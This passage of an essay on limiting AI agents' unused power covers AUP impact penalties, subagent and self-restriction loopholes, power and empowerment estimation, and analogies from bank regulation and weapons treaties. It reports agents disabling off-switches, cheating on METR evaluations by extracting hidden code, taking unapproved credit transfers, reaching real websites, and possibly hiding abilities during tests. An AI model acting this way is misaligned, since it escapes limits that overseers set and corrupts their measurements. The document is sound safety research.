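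These are early results from very small worlds, and the planning agents had perfect models. None of the rooms lets an agent build up power to use later. *Correction* comes closest, but it tests whether an agent gives up power it already has.

In a follow-up, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in much larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to their neighbours. The agent used only one random auxiliary goal, yet it completed its task and avoided many side effects with modest overhead. This is better evidence that AUP can work in complex environments, though it still mostly concerns avoiding damage.

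### The price of nine accounts

Suppose the purchasing agent has a large set of random auxiliary goals, each giving every possible ending on day ten an independent reward between 0 and 1. We average the penalty over these goals and ignore discounting, scaling and the budget. With $k$ accounts on day ten, the agent's average attainable value is $2^k/(2^k+1)$, the same as for POWER.

On day one, opening an account keeps nine accounts within reach by day ten. Doing nothing today still leaves eight obtainable. If the agent goes on optimally after today's choice, the charge is

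$$\frac{512}{513} - \frac{256}{257} \approx 0.0019 .$$

An agent that opens an account every day faces the same comparison each day, so its total penalty for going from no accounts to nine is only about 0.017. The penalty is this low because $Q$ is calculated as if an agent that does nothing today will start opening accounts tomorrow. Each day's penalty therefore covers only one day's delay, and the agent is never penalized for the total number of accounts it has accumulated.

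Turner and colleagues discuss the same problem under the heading of delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. If it disables the switch now, it can collect $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at $\gamma = 0.996$. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step and collect 249. The penalty is the difference, which is 1. If the penalty instead compared disabling the switch with actually being shut down, it would be 250. The model-free agent failed *Correction* because the penalty was so small.

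Their solution is to run both branches forward with no-ops before comparing them. The agent acts first in one branch and does nothing throughout in the other. The planning agents ran both branches to step nine. By then, the agent had shut down in the branch where it did nothing, so disabling the switch incurred a large penalty.

For the purchasing agent, we can continue both branches with no-ops until the morning of day ten. Opening the first account therefore means having one account on day ten instead of none, and the penalty is $2/3 - 1/2$. The later penalties are calculated the same way.

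| Account | Charge if the agent continues optimally | Charge if both branches continue with no-ops |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0019 | 0.167 |
| Second | 0.0019 | 0.133 |
| Third | 0.0019 | 0.089 |
| Fourth to ninth, together | 0.012 | 0.109 |
| All nine | 0.017 | 0.498 |

The no-op charges sum to $512/513 - 1/2$, the full difference between having nine accounts on day ten and having none.

This difference can change what the agent does. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, the agent earns one point per order, and its budget allows three orders. It thinks there is a 1% chance that an operator will lift the cap before day ten, so each account beyond the third is worth an expected 0.01 points. With a penalty of 0.0019 per account, the agent opens all nine. With the no-op comparison, the penalty for the six spare accounts is 0.109, which exceeds their expected value of 0.06, so the agent stops at three.

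The optimal-continuation version also gives the agent an incentive to open accounts early. The penalty for three accounts is less than 0.006 if the agent opens them on the first three days, but 0.267 if it waits until days seven to nine, when it has no time left to catch up. With no-ops, the penalty is 0.389 regardless of when the agent opens them.

### Moving power into another agent

AUP bases its penalty on what the agent itself could attain. Armstrong (2020) objects in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent could avoid the penalty by building a *subagent*, another system that acts for it. If the purchasing agent sets up a second program that opens accounts with nine merchants and doesn't obey it, the agent's own ability to pursue the auxiliary goals need not change, so the penalty may be zero despite the new accounts. Under stepwise inaction, the agent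 can then do nothing forever without further penalty.

This works only if the agent gives up some control. If it could tell the program what to order, those orders would count among the things it could bring about, and the penalty would rise. The bakery still loses its flour no matter who controls the accounts.

If the penalty uses an inaction baseline, it still restricts the subagent somewhat. The subagent can put itself in a position to achieve the auxiliary goals, but it can't achieve them without triggering the penalty. The penalty therefore limits only the use of power, which is a serious problem for AUP because its purpose was to penalize unused power. Armstrong concludes that subagents can let an agent become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker. The problem is therefore less serious for relative reachability, which mainly guards against lost abilities.

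An obvious repair would be to include the subagent's power in the penalty. This requires defining a subagent, which is hard. Armstrong compares a program that can only move in a straight line with a boulder rolling downhill. It makes little sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved if it had chosen another route, and the same may be true of the program.

A commenter on Armstrong's essay points out that the penalty also doesn't distinguish subagents from people. If the designer removed the no-op comparison to close the loophole, the agent would have an incentive to stop anybody nearby from becoming too good at an auxiliary goal.

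*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes a related problem in a simulated car factory. The factory's agent must stop making petrol cars when people press a button, and one version correctly avoids building a second assembly line that nobody can stop. But its reward function counts only finished cars, so if it builds a subagent that makes petrol engines, it has no incentive to give that subagent a stop function.

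Holtman suggests several replies. An agent that is unsure what goals it will have later has a reason to build subagents it can redirect. Society could make sure that the cheapest components come with stop functions. The designer could also penalise unstoppable subagents directly, but would have to define "stopped" and "created by the agent" with few loopholes. For example, if the agent subsidises a hobby club where people build engines for fun, it is unclear whether stopping the subagent should mean disbanding the club.

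In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) adds penalties that closely resemble AUP's but serve a different purpose. They penalise the agent for letting latent abilities decay, so that a petrol car factory can still switch to making electric cars, or even paperclips. A deployer may want an agent to keep power it isn't using. Holtman expects such penalties to favour subagents that are easy to stop or redirect, at least where resources are limited and the future is uncertain. But he describes the mathematics of subagent safety as still largely open, and notes that creating an unstoppable subagent can be a winning move in some competitive situations.

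### Self-imposed restrictions

Armstrong argues that an agent can evade the penalty for gaining power even without a subagent, by restricting its own future actions. He imagines a robot that is penalized for getting close to a red button, because it could then reach the button quickly. If it first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can pass near the button without gaining any ability to press it.

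Sometimes a deployer would want the agent to restrict itself. A purchasing agent that permanently destroys its passwords for six suppliers really has less power. A restriction is dangerous when it limits what the agent can do for the auxiliary goals but not for its own goal. Suppose the agent arranges for its accounts to accept only orders that serve its own goal. Opening all nine accounts then adds almost nothing to what it could do for the auxiliary goals, so the penalty is close to zero, even though the agent has all the accounts it needs for its own goal.

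In 2020, Turner proposed removing this gap by using the agent's own goal as the auxiliary goal. An agent mostly wants power so that it can achieve its own goal, so it can't hide a useful gain from a penalty on its ability to achieve that goal. The new version charges only for gains:

$$\lambda \, \frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)\right],\; 0\right)}{V^*_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)} ,$$

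where $s_a$ is the next state if the agent takes action $a$, and $s_\varnothing$ is the next state if it does nothing. The formula leaves out the immediate reward, so the agent can collect reward now without paying for it. The denominator is what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. If that is zero, the agent simply does nothing.

Turner tried the proposal on *Correction*, where the agent disabled the off-switch only at weights up to 0.125, compared with weights up to 1 for the original model-free version.

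In the purchasing example, suppose the agent earns one point per order and has an enforced cap of three. It does nothing until day seven, because until then it can still get three accounts in time. Each account it opens after that earns one point and incurs a penalty of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, it opens three and stops, as the deployer wants. Without the cap, it opens nine accounts if $\lambda$ is below 1 and none if $\lambda$ is above 1.

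Critics raised this all-or-nothing behavior as a general objection, arguing that the agent would tend either to do nothing or simply to maximise its reward, depending on the penalty's weight. They also questioned whether anyone can pursue a goal over time without becoming better able to achieve it. Turner replied that one can tell a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. The instruction seems reasonable, but it is hard to say whether repairing a broken machine or making people work longer hours would violate it.

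Another objection is that these penalties can miss harm that brings the agent no power. An agent that designs viruses in a laboratory would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, because they make it better at its job, but it might not be penalized for accidentally letting a virus escape. AUP with random goals is more likely to detect such an accident, since a pandemic would interfere with many of those goals.

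The proposal doesn't fully answer Armstrong either. Turner largely accepted his point that an agent able to put arbitrary restrictions on its own future could still undermine the penalty, this time by exploiting the specific way the penalty measures inaction.

### How much usefulness the penalty costs

An agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, so the penalty's weight must be low enough to allow useful work. Some researchers doubt that the whole approach will achieve much. In a passage quoted in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Oliver Habryka explained a grant that supported Turner's way of doing research, but wrote that the approach was very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on what he saw as the core problems of AI alignment.

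The purchasing example shows one source of the difficulty. With the no-op comparison, the three accounts the agent needs for its job add 0.389 to the penalty, and the six spare ones add only 0.109. The first few options help most with random goals, so the penalty falls most heavily on the accounts the deployer wants the agent to have.

AUP also penalizes placing orders. Any round of orders leads to a different ending from ordering nothing, and two independent rewards between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so the penalty is $\lambda/3$ however many orders the round includes. Raising $\lambda$ to 6 would make the optimal-continuation version deter the spare accounts, but the penalty for a round of orders would then take away two of the three points the agent can earn.

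Turner and colleagues suggest that the designer start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. This works well with the no-op comparison and a 1% chance that the cap will be removed. The agent does nothing until the weight falls to about 4.15, and then opens three accounts and places three orders.

If the agent puts that chance at 10%, each spare account is worth 0.1 of a point. As the weight falls, the agent first acts when it reaches about 4.3, and it opens all nine accounts. If the cap stays in force, the agent still places only three orders, so a deployer who judged the weight by the orders alone would think the weight was right.

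## How unused power can be estimated

The agent that opened nine accounts and placed three orders looked harmless because its deployer counted only the orders. Nobody can observe unused power directly, so the deployer would have had to estimate what the six idle accounts let the agent do. A deployer can count an agent's resources, test its abilities, or calculate its options from a model of its surroundings. These methods err in different directions, which matters when deciding how tight a limit should be.

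### Counting resources

Money, computing power, accounts and running copies of an agent leave records, so a deployer can count them even if the agent never uses them. But treating the total as the agent's power would be the vehicle fallacy, and agents with equal totals can have very unequal power. Two agents might each have $10,000, but one might need a signature for every payment above $50. If ten copies of an agent share one account with a supplier that accepts one order a day, they can't order more than a single copy could.

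An experiment in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) shows how large the difference can be. The researchers removed the automatic login from a simulated shop's administration site, so an agent had to find the username and password on another page and type them in. Every agent had the same access to the password. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, logged in during 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. The smaller GPT-4o-mini, with the same memory, logged in during none of its 182 runs.

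There is still a good reason to count resources. If extra resources only add options, they can't reduce what an agent could achieve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states this as an inequality. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of policies an agent can follow now, and let $\Pi_2$ be a set that contains all of those and perhaps others. If $V(\pi)$ is the expected value of policy $\pi$ for a fixed goal, then

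$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi) .$$

The supremum, written $\sup$, is the highest value that the policies in a set reach or come arbitrarily close to. Every policy in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so the larger set's supremum is at least as high. This is true for each goal, so it is also true for an average over goals.

The inequality requires the same goal, environment and history so far on both sides, and the old options must remain available with the same values and no added penalty. The purchasing example meets these conditions, but the two sides may still be equal. If each order earns one point and a cap of three is enforced, the best attainable total is 3 with either three or nine accounts.

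Real acquisitions often break the conditions, because they can take time, change the environment or provoke a response. For example, if a ninth application triggers a fraud check that freezes every account, the agent can't order anything even though it has nine accounts.

A count of an agent's resources overestimates its power when the resources overlap, interfere with each other or don't work. It underestimates power when it misses resources, which is the more worrying error for a safety limit. For example, before GPT-4o typed in the password, a list of the accounts it was logged in to would have omitted the administration site, even though GPT-4o had about a 75% chance of getting in.

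### Testing abilities

A test prompts the agent to use an ability while somebody watches. If the purchasing agent orders through all nine accounts in a trial, the deployer knows it can, at least under those conditions. If it doesn't, the deployer has much weaker evidence that it can't.

Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose an agent fails $n$ independent trials in a row. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as

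$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

Song and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without any memory of earlier steps, and it failed to log in all 20 times. By this formula, 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. For GPT-4o-mini, which failed 182 times, the upper limit is 1.6%. But each limit applies only to the set-up tested. Giving GPT-4o a memory of one step raised its success rate from zero to 75%, so anyone who had tested only the version without memory would have badly underestimated the model.

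An agent may also withhold an ability it has, which is harder to rule out when the model can detect that it is being tested. Tests therefore tend to underestimate ability. But Polsby's demand for evidence still applies, and a failed test does not prove that an agent has a hidden ability.

A test can overestimate ability if the agent cheats. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem while trying to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task an agent completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human rather than how long the agent can run.

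METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores runs that involve cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
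| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from under two working days to more than five years of full-time work. By comparison, METR's estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The ranking of models is also uncertain. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of the state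 of the art.

None of the three scoring rules is quite right for someone setting a limit on power. Marking a cheating run as a failure makes sense when measuring whether the model can write the software. But a model that extracts hidden code has shown that it can get information the testers meant to keep from it, and a deployer would want to know about that ability too.

A time horizon also measures only an agent's ability at tasks, which is one part of its power. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon would be the same whether it had nine purchasing accounts or none.

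### Calculating power from a model

A calculation can combine abilities with resources because it starts from what would happen after each possible action. The calculation was easy in the purchasing agent's case because there were at most 512 endings and every account worked.

POWER cannot be computed exactly for an agent on the open internet. Turner and colleagues define it only for environments with finitely many states and actions, where every transition has a known probability. They also note that finding the best policy for even one goal is hard, and POWER may average over uncountably many goals.

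The number of goals is manageable because one can sample them. For the agent with one account, whose POWER is 0.667, a sample of 1,000 random goals would usually give an estimate within about 0.015 of the true value. The transition probabilities are much harder to estimate. For an agent that can send email, they would have to cover everyone who might reply and what each of them might do next.

Any usable model therefore leaves things out. If it leaves out options, such as a supplier who also takes orders by phone, the inequality for added options implies that the calculated value can only be too low or right. If it leaves out obstacles, such as a credit check on large orders, the value can be too high, and POWER's assumption of perfect planning raises it further. A deployer can't tell in advance which of these errors will be larger.

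### Estimating empowerment from an agent's records

Song and colleagues avoid writing down a model of the environment. They estimate influence from records of what an agent did and what happened afterwards. Their measure, *effective empowerment*, is

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[\, I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t) \,\right],$$

where $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later, and the average covers the states that the agent actually visits under its policy $\pi$. It differs from ordinary empowerment in using the actions the agent tends to take, not the mixture of actions that would carry the most information.

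Their program, EELMA, works from text. An encoder turns each observation and action into a short list of numbers. Two scoring functions then learn to pick out the observation that really came later from among observations belonging to other runs. One function uses only the current observation, and the other uses the action as well. If knowing the action makes the later observation easier to pick out, the action probably influenced it. In theory, the difference between the scores approximates

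$$\log \frac{P(s_* \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s_* \mid s_t)},$$

so an action that doubles the probability of a later state contributes one bit. The average difference is the estimate.

The researchers first tried EELMA on two text puzzles small enough that the true values could be calculated directly: a five-by-five grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi with four disks. The estimates ranked the states in much the same order as the direct calculation, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When another language model reworded the descriptions, the average estimate for the grid stayed close to the true value (0.155 bits against 0.134), but the average for the Tower of Hanoi fell to 0.025 bits, against a true value of 0.295.

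Without an instruction to reason before acting, the agent's effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid puzzle and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, although the rules allowed the same moves. The measure therefore reflects the agent's competence, which ordinary POWER does not.

The researchers then tested four models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On three of the four sites, models with higher effective empowerment also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site, there was no clear relationship. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, so the measure is at best a rough guide to performance.

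Some of EELMA's scores were too high. In a simulated retail service desk, smaller models made up many different invalid commands and received many different error messages. EELMA counted this variety as influence, so the weakest models got the highest scores.

Qwen2.5-32B's high score on the simulated Reddit site is harder to classify. In about 40% of its runs, the model left the simulation and visited real websites, apparently because it confused the copy with the real Reddit. Song and colleagues consider the score inflated because these visits didn't help with the task. But the score may be partly right as a measure of power, since an agent can affect more if it can reach the open internet.

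The more serious drawback of using effective empowerment to estimate *unused* power is that it depends on what the agent does. On day ten, the purchasing agent has nine accounts and no budget. If we count only which suppliers ship, its ordinary empowerment is nine bits. If it chooses at random from all the subsets of three particular accounts and never uses the other six, its effective empowerment is three bits, the same as if the other six did not exist. If it always places the same orders, its effective empowerment is zero.

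A tester can reduce this error by giving the agent many different goals, some of which need the idle accounts. Song and colleagues similarly use varied goals to collect their runs. But the estimate then becomes a kind of test, and an agent that declines to use an account will again look unable to use it.

The login experiment suggests a more promising use for an estimator like this. It might alert a deployer the moment an agent gains access, even if no one had listed logins as something to watch for. Typing a valid username or password scored 0.268 bits on average, against −0.094 for invalid attempts. (True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative score comes from approximation error.) However, the agent in these runs was trying to complete tasks inside the site. An agent that logged in and then waited would leave less evidence of its access, and might score much lower.

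### What current agents have acquired

Researchers have also begun to measure how often agents take more than their tasks require. These measurements are evidence of an agent's *propensity*, or what it tends to choose, so a low rate does not establish an upper limit on the power it has.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models run a simulated Linux computer, with 2,800 tasks in total. It defined the minimum access and resources needed for each task, and another language model flagged actions that went beyond this minimum. Human reviewers upheld 40 of the 51 flags. After correction, the rate of power-seeking was between 0 and 1.54% for six of the models and 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's excess looked more like confusion, since it started on queued future tasks without being asked.

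These rates may underestimate unused access because Azarm and colleagues tuned the flagging model to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where that was standard practice. They also describe models that enabled administrator logins or set administrator passwords, which could create lasting access. But the rates don't separate access that a model only kept from access that it later used.

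*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports tests of ten models on seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking computing credits from another team without approval. The models took the shortcut, or tried to, in 86 of 1,680 runs (about 5%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. According to a review, the agent was trying to complete its task in 83 of the 86. The count rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210 when the researchers blocked the official procedure. When the rules permitted the shortcut but it no longer helped with the task, agents took it less often.

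In one run, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and transferred exactly 500, which looks more like taking resources for immediate use than stockpiling. In a matching run, GPT-5.5 faced the same blocked procedure, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. It had the same transfer tool, so it had at least roughly the same power, but a log of transfers would contain no entry for GPT-5.5 because it did not use that power.

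However, the tasks were short and gave agents little reason to save anything. The clearest opportunity to do so was a customer-support task in which the agent could leave hidden notes for future sessions. That task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 cases.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is of little help in estimating unused power. OpenAI shared reports of incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts to get around restrictions. METR, which worked under a non-disclosure agreement, describes these incidents only in general terms and does not say whether the model gained access it did not use.

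None of this evidence shows how much unused access current agents build up. Researchers could measure it by recording, at the end of each task, what access the agent still had and how much of it the agent had ever used. For the purchasing agent, that record would show nine open accounts, three of which it had used.

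## Charging for both held and used power

A deployer who records both open accounts and used ones can charge for both. Suppose each unit of change still costs one unit of budget, and each account the agent holds but has not used costs a fraction $c$ of a unit. If the agent has made $u$ units of change and holds $h$ unused accounts, the rule is

$$u + c\,h \le B .$$

The software applies the rule both before the agent opens an account and before it places an order. Until the first order, $u$ is zero, so the agent can hold at most $B/c$ accounts. With $B = 3$ and $c = 0.4$, $B/c$ is 7.5, so the agent can open seven accounts. An eighth would bring the charge to 3.2, so the software would block it. The limit falls to three accounts if $c = 1$. If $c = 0$, the budget sets no limit, and the agent stops at nine only because it runs out of days.

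As long as the check on orders works, the agent makes at most three units of change whatever $c$ is. The holding charge matters when that check fails, for instance because the software reads the total only after the round. The agent can then release up to nine orders in one step under the use charge, seven with $c = 0.4$ and three with $c = 1$. A deployer who could tolerate five units of change in one bad round, but not six, would set $c$ at 0.6.

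This assumes that the check on opening accounts still works when the check on orders fails, which is doubtful if one program does both. But accounts build up over days, so an operator has time to notice an eighth one, whereas a round of orders is over in a single step.

The charge depends on how many accounts are open now, and the agent gets the fraction back when it closes one. A rent, like the charge for item-weeks of storage in the simulated warehouse, would also depend on how long each account stayed open. An agent able to open ninety accounts in a minute could do so just before ordering and owe almost no rent.

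### What the ceiling costs

Idle accounts take up budget that the agent needs for orders. Using an idle account raises the charge by $1 - c$, so for $c$ below 1, an agent with $n$ accounts can use at most $(B - cn)/(1 - c)$ of them. With $c = 0.4$:

| Open accounts | Charge before any orders | Budget left | Most accounts it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
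| 6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

An agent holding six accounts can order through only one of them, and an agent holding seven can't order at all. If the deployer lets agents close accounts first, the agent with six can close three and order through the other three. The deployer should be happy with that, since the agent has given up its spare power to place those orders.

Some jobs need a wide choice of merchants more than they need many orders, which is a reason to set $c$ below 1, even though $c = 1$ may seem simpler. Suppose the agent has to place one order with the cheapest merchant, and each merchant's price on day ten is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $200. The expected lowest price is $125 with three accounts and about $114 with six. The agent can hold six accounts and buy from one merchant if $c = 0.4$, but not if $c = 1$, which allows three accounts and three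 orders.

The next table compares the rules, with the example continuing to day eleven and the budget not refilling.

| Rule | Most accounts | Most orders on day ten | Most orders on days ten and eleven | Most orders in one round if the order check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use charge, budget of 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Holding limit of 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Combined, $c = 0.4$ | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
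| Combined, $c = 1$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A holding limit alone doesn't stop the agent from ordering through the same three accounts every day. The combined charge does, because past orders keep counting toward it. But it leaves a smaller gap, because it adds nothing for keeping a used account open, even though the agent could use that account again in a later lapse. Charging $c$ for every open account, used or not, would close the gap, but at $c = 0.4$ the agent could then never place more than two orders.

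Unlike the AUP penalty, this ceiling doesn't depend on how much the agent would gain from another account. But it has the same errors as any resource count, because it counts accounts rather than what the agent can do with them. A deployer could reduce those errors by using different fractions for different accounts, perhaps 0.1 for an account with a florist and 1 for one with the company's bank.

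### Credit lines that nobody has drawn

Bank regulators already use a charge of this kind. A customer with a credit line can borrow up to its limit, so the part she hasn't borrowed is an unused power over the bank's money. The Basel Committee, which sets international minimum standards for banks, has them count a fraction of it. Its rules appear on the website of the BIS, the Bank for International Settlements. The bank multiplies the undrawn amount by a *credit conversion factor* and adds the result to what the customer has already borrowed. The current factors, in force since 2023, are:

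| Factor | Main items |
|---|---|
| 100% | General guarantees of a client's debts; commitments that are certain to be drawn |
| 50% | Facilities that back a client's future issues of notes; performance bonds and bid bonds |
| 40% | Other commitments, including ordinary credit lines |
| 20% | Trade letters of credit that last under a year and pay themselves off from the goods |
| 10% | Commitments that the bank can cancel at any time without notice |

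Suppose a customer has a personal credit line of €100,000 and has drawn €40,000. The other €60,000 counts as €24,000, so the bank's exposure is €64,000. Ordinary retail lending has a risk weight of 75%, which gives €48,000 of risk-weighted assets. At the Basel minimum of 8%, the bank needs €3,840 of capital, and €1,440 of that is for money the customer hasn't borrowed. If the bank could cancel the line without notice, the capital requirement would fall to €2,760.

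Even where a bank has the right to cancel, the Committee tells national supervisors to consider what might stop it from cancelling in practice, and to consider a higher factor where something would. A&O Shearman's *EBA publishes final RTS for off-balance conversion factors under CRR* (2025) reports that the European Banking Authority has drafted standards on those constraints and on how to allocate items to the different percentages. Likewise, an agent's account might deserve a lower $c$ if the operator can close it at once than if closing it takes a week's notice. An agent may be able to place nine orders before anyone has read the alert, so the lower $c$ is justified only if the operator would react in time.

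National regulators may also exempt some arrangements with business clients altogether. To qualify, the bank must charge no fee for the arrangement, and the client must apply for every drawdown. The bank must also check the client's credit immediately before each drawdown and be free to refuse it. The equivalent for an agent is an account where a person approves every order. Such an account gives the agent little more than the ability to ask, so a $c$ near zero seems reasonable, provided the person reads the requests.

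The comparison with banks fails first because an agent's unused power is hard to count. In the Basel rules, a commitment is a contractual arrangement that the bank has offered and the client has accepted, so the bank has a copy and knows the limit in euros. But an agent can hold power that nobody offered it, such as a password that a colleague left in a shared file, and that password has no face value.

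It also fails because it relies on averages. A factor of 40% can work well across thousands of customers who draw on their credit for different reasons and at different times. But the purchasing agent decides for all its accounts at once, so they can go from idle to fully used in a single round. A deployer should therefore set $c$ according to the worst round she could bear, not the number of accounts the agent has usually used.

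### From banning use to banning possession

The first law on chemical and biological weapons, the 1925 Geneva Protocol, banned only their use in war. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that states remained free to develop, produce and stockpile them. The protocol was also a contract among its parties, so if one side in a war broke it, the other could retaliate in kind. Many governments said so when they joined. A ban like that gives a state a reason to keep a stockpile, and once a state breaks the ban, the damage depends on how large the stockpiles are. Nine accounts behind a faulty order check pose the same problem.

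Later treaties banned possession. The 1972 convention on biological weapons, which now has 189 parties, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain them, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention does the same for chemical weapons. It also bans their use and military preparations to use them, according to *Article I General Obligations* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. As Zanders points out, both treaties apply "never under any circumstances", so one state's violation doesn't release the others.

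People saw both the case for this step and its difficulty much earlier. In 1920 the French delegate René Viviani told a League of Nations committee that nobody could prevent the use of poison gas without preventing its manufacture, and that its manufacture would be harder to prevent than that of guns and ammunition. Many of the chemicals also had commercial uses. The League's military advisers thought that limiting peacetime production would not restrict wartime use.

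The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), allows for commercial uses in its definition of a weapon. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The same drum of chlorine may therefore be a weapon in one warehouse but not in another that holds it for water treatment. Under a similar test, a purchasing agent with nine accounts and three orders to place could hold three accounts freely, and only the six spare ones would count. Someone would have to write down the agent's job before the test could be applied.

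The convention also covers the means of making weapons. It measures a plant's production capacity by the amount the plant could make in a year, as shown by test runs or, if there are none, as calculated from its design. An agent that can open ninety accounts in a minute has a similar capacity to produce accounts, and a limit on the number of open accounts would not cover it. In the purchasing example, the restriction to one new account a day does.

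### Inspecting what somebody holds

A ban on possession can be enforced only as far as inspectors know what exists. The 1993 convention gives them very strong formal powers. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* describes challenge inspections "any time, anywhere", which no party may refuse.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it declared, and the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have also been destroyed. Yet OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that after 12 years the inspectors still could not accept the declaration as accurate and complete. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the inspectors had information pointing to more than 100 others, and in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Even a known holding can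 move, and the same report mentions 75 undeclared cylinders that disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area.

The breakthrough came after a change of government. The new authorities gave inspectors access to sites and handed over what they count as more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Inspectors have since verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*. For biological weapons, states are still negotiating what future talks on verification should cover. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) noted in August that the working group had five working days left before its mandate ended.

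A deployer has an advantage over these inspectors because she controls the computers her agent runs on and can list its permissions there at any time without anyone's consent. But an agent can copy a password into a note in a second and leave the original where it was, whereas a bomb takes a factory to make and stays in one place until somebody moves it. An account with an outside merchant may appear only in the merchant's records. A deployer who checks every permission on her own systems could therefore still miss others, which would put her in the same position as the inspectors who verified all 27 declared facilities.

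Deciding what counts as a holding is also harder for AI agents than for chemical weapons. A rocket designed to release nerve agent has no peaceful use, but almost everything held by an AI agent doing office work has a legitimate one. The agent can use an email account to order flour, reset a password or persuade somebody to open a door, so it is unclear whether the account should count as one holding or three.

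### Permissions that expire

A deployer can avoid some of this counting by making permissions temporary. Suppose each purchasing account closes by itself at the end of the third day after the agent opens it. On the morning of day ten, only the accounts from days seven, eight and nine are still open, so the agent holds three however busy it has been. In general, if permissions can't be renewed,

$$\text{most held at once} \le \text{most opened per day} \times \text{days each one lasts} .$$

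This works without a register of open accounts, but it does require someone to control how fast new accounts are opened. At ten new accounts a day, the same three-day lifetime would allow thirty to be open at once.

A permission with a fixed lifetime may expire halfway through a task or outlast it by days. The alternative is to end the permission when the task ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies coding agents that keep permissions after they stop needing them, and proposes granting such permissions for one part of a task and withdrawing them when that part is finished.

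The agent shouldn't decide when a task is over, since it could keep a permission indefinitely by leaving the task open. A purchase might instead count as over when the supplier records the delivery. Expiry also doesn't recover what the agent obtained while the permission lasted, such as a copy of the customer list or a second login it created through the first. A deployer who knows about the second login can make it expire with the first, but she can't do this for the copied list.

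Expiry and the combined charge each partly make up for the other's gaps. A large job may legitimately need many permissions at once. Expiry then sets no useful limit, but the charge still does. However, the charge gives an agent with spare budget no reason to close anything. An agent that holds six accounts to buy from one merchant can keep the other five after the flour arrives, unless they expire with the job.
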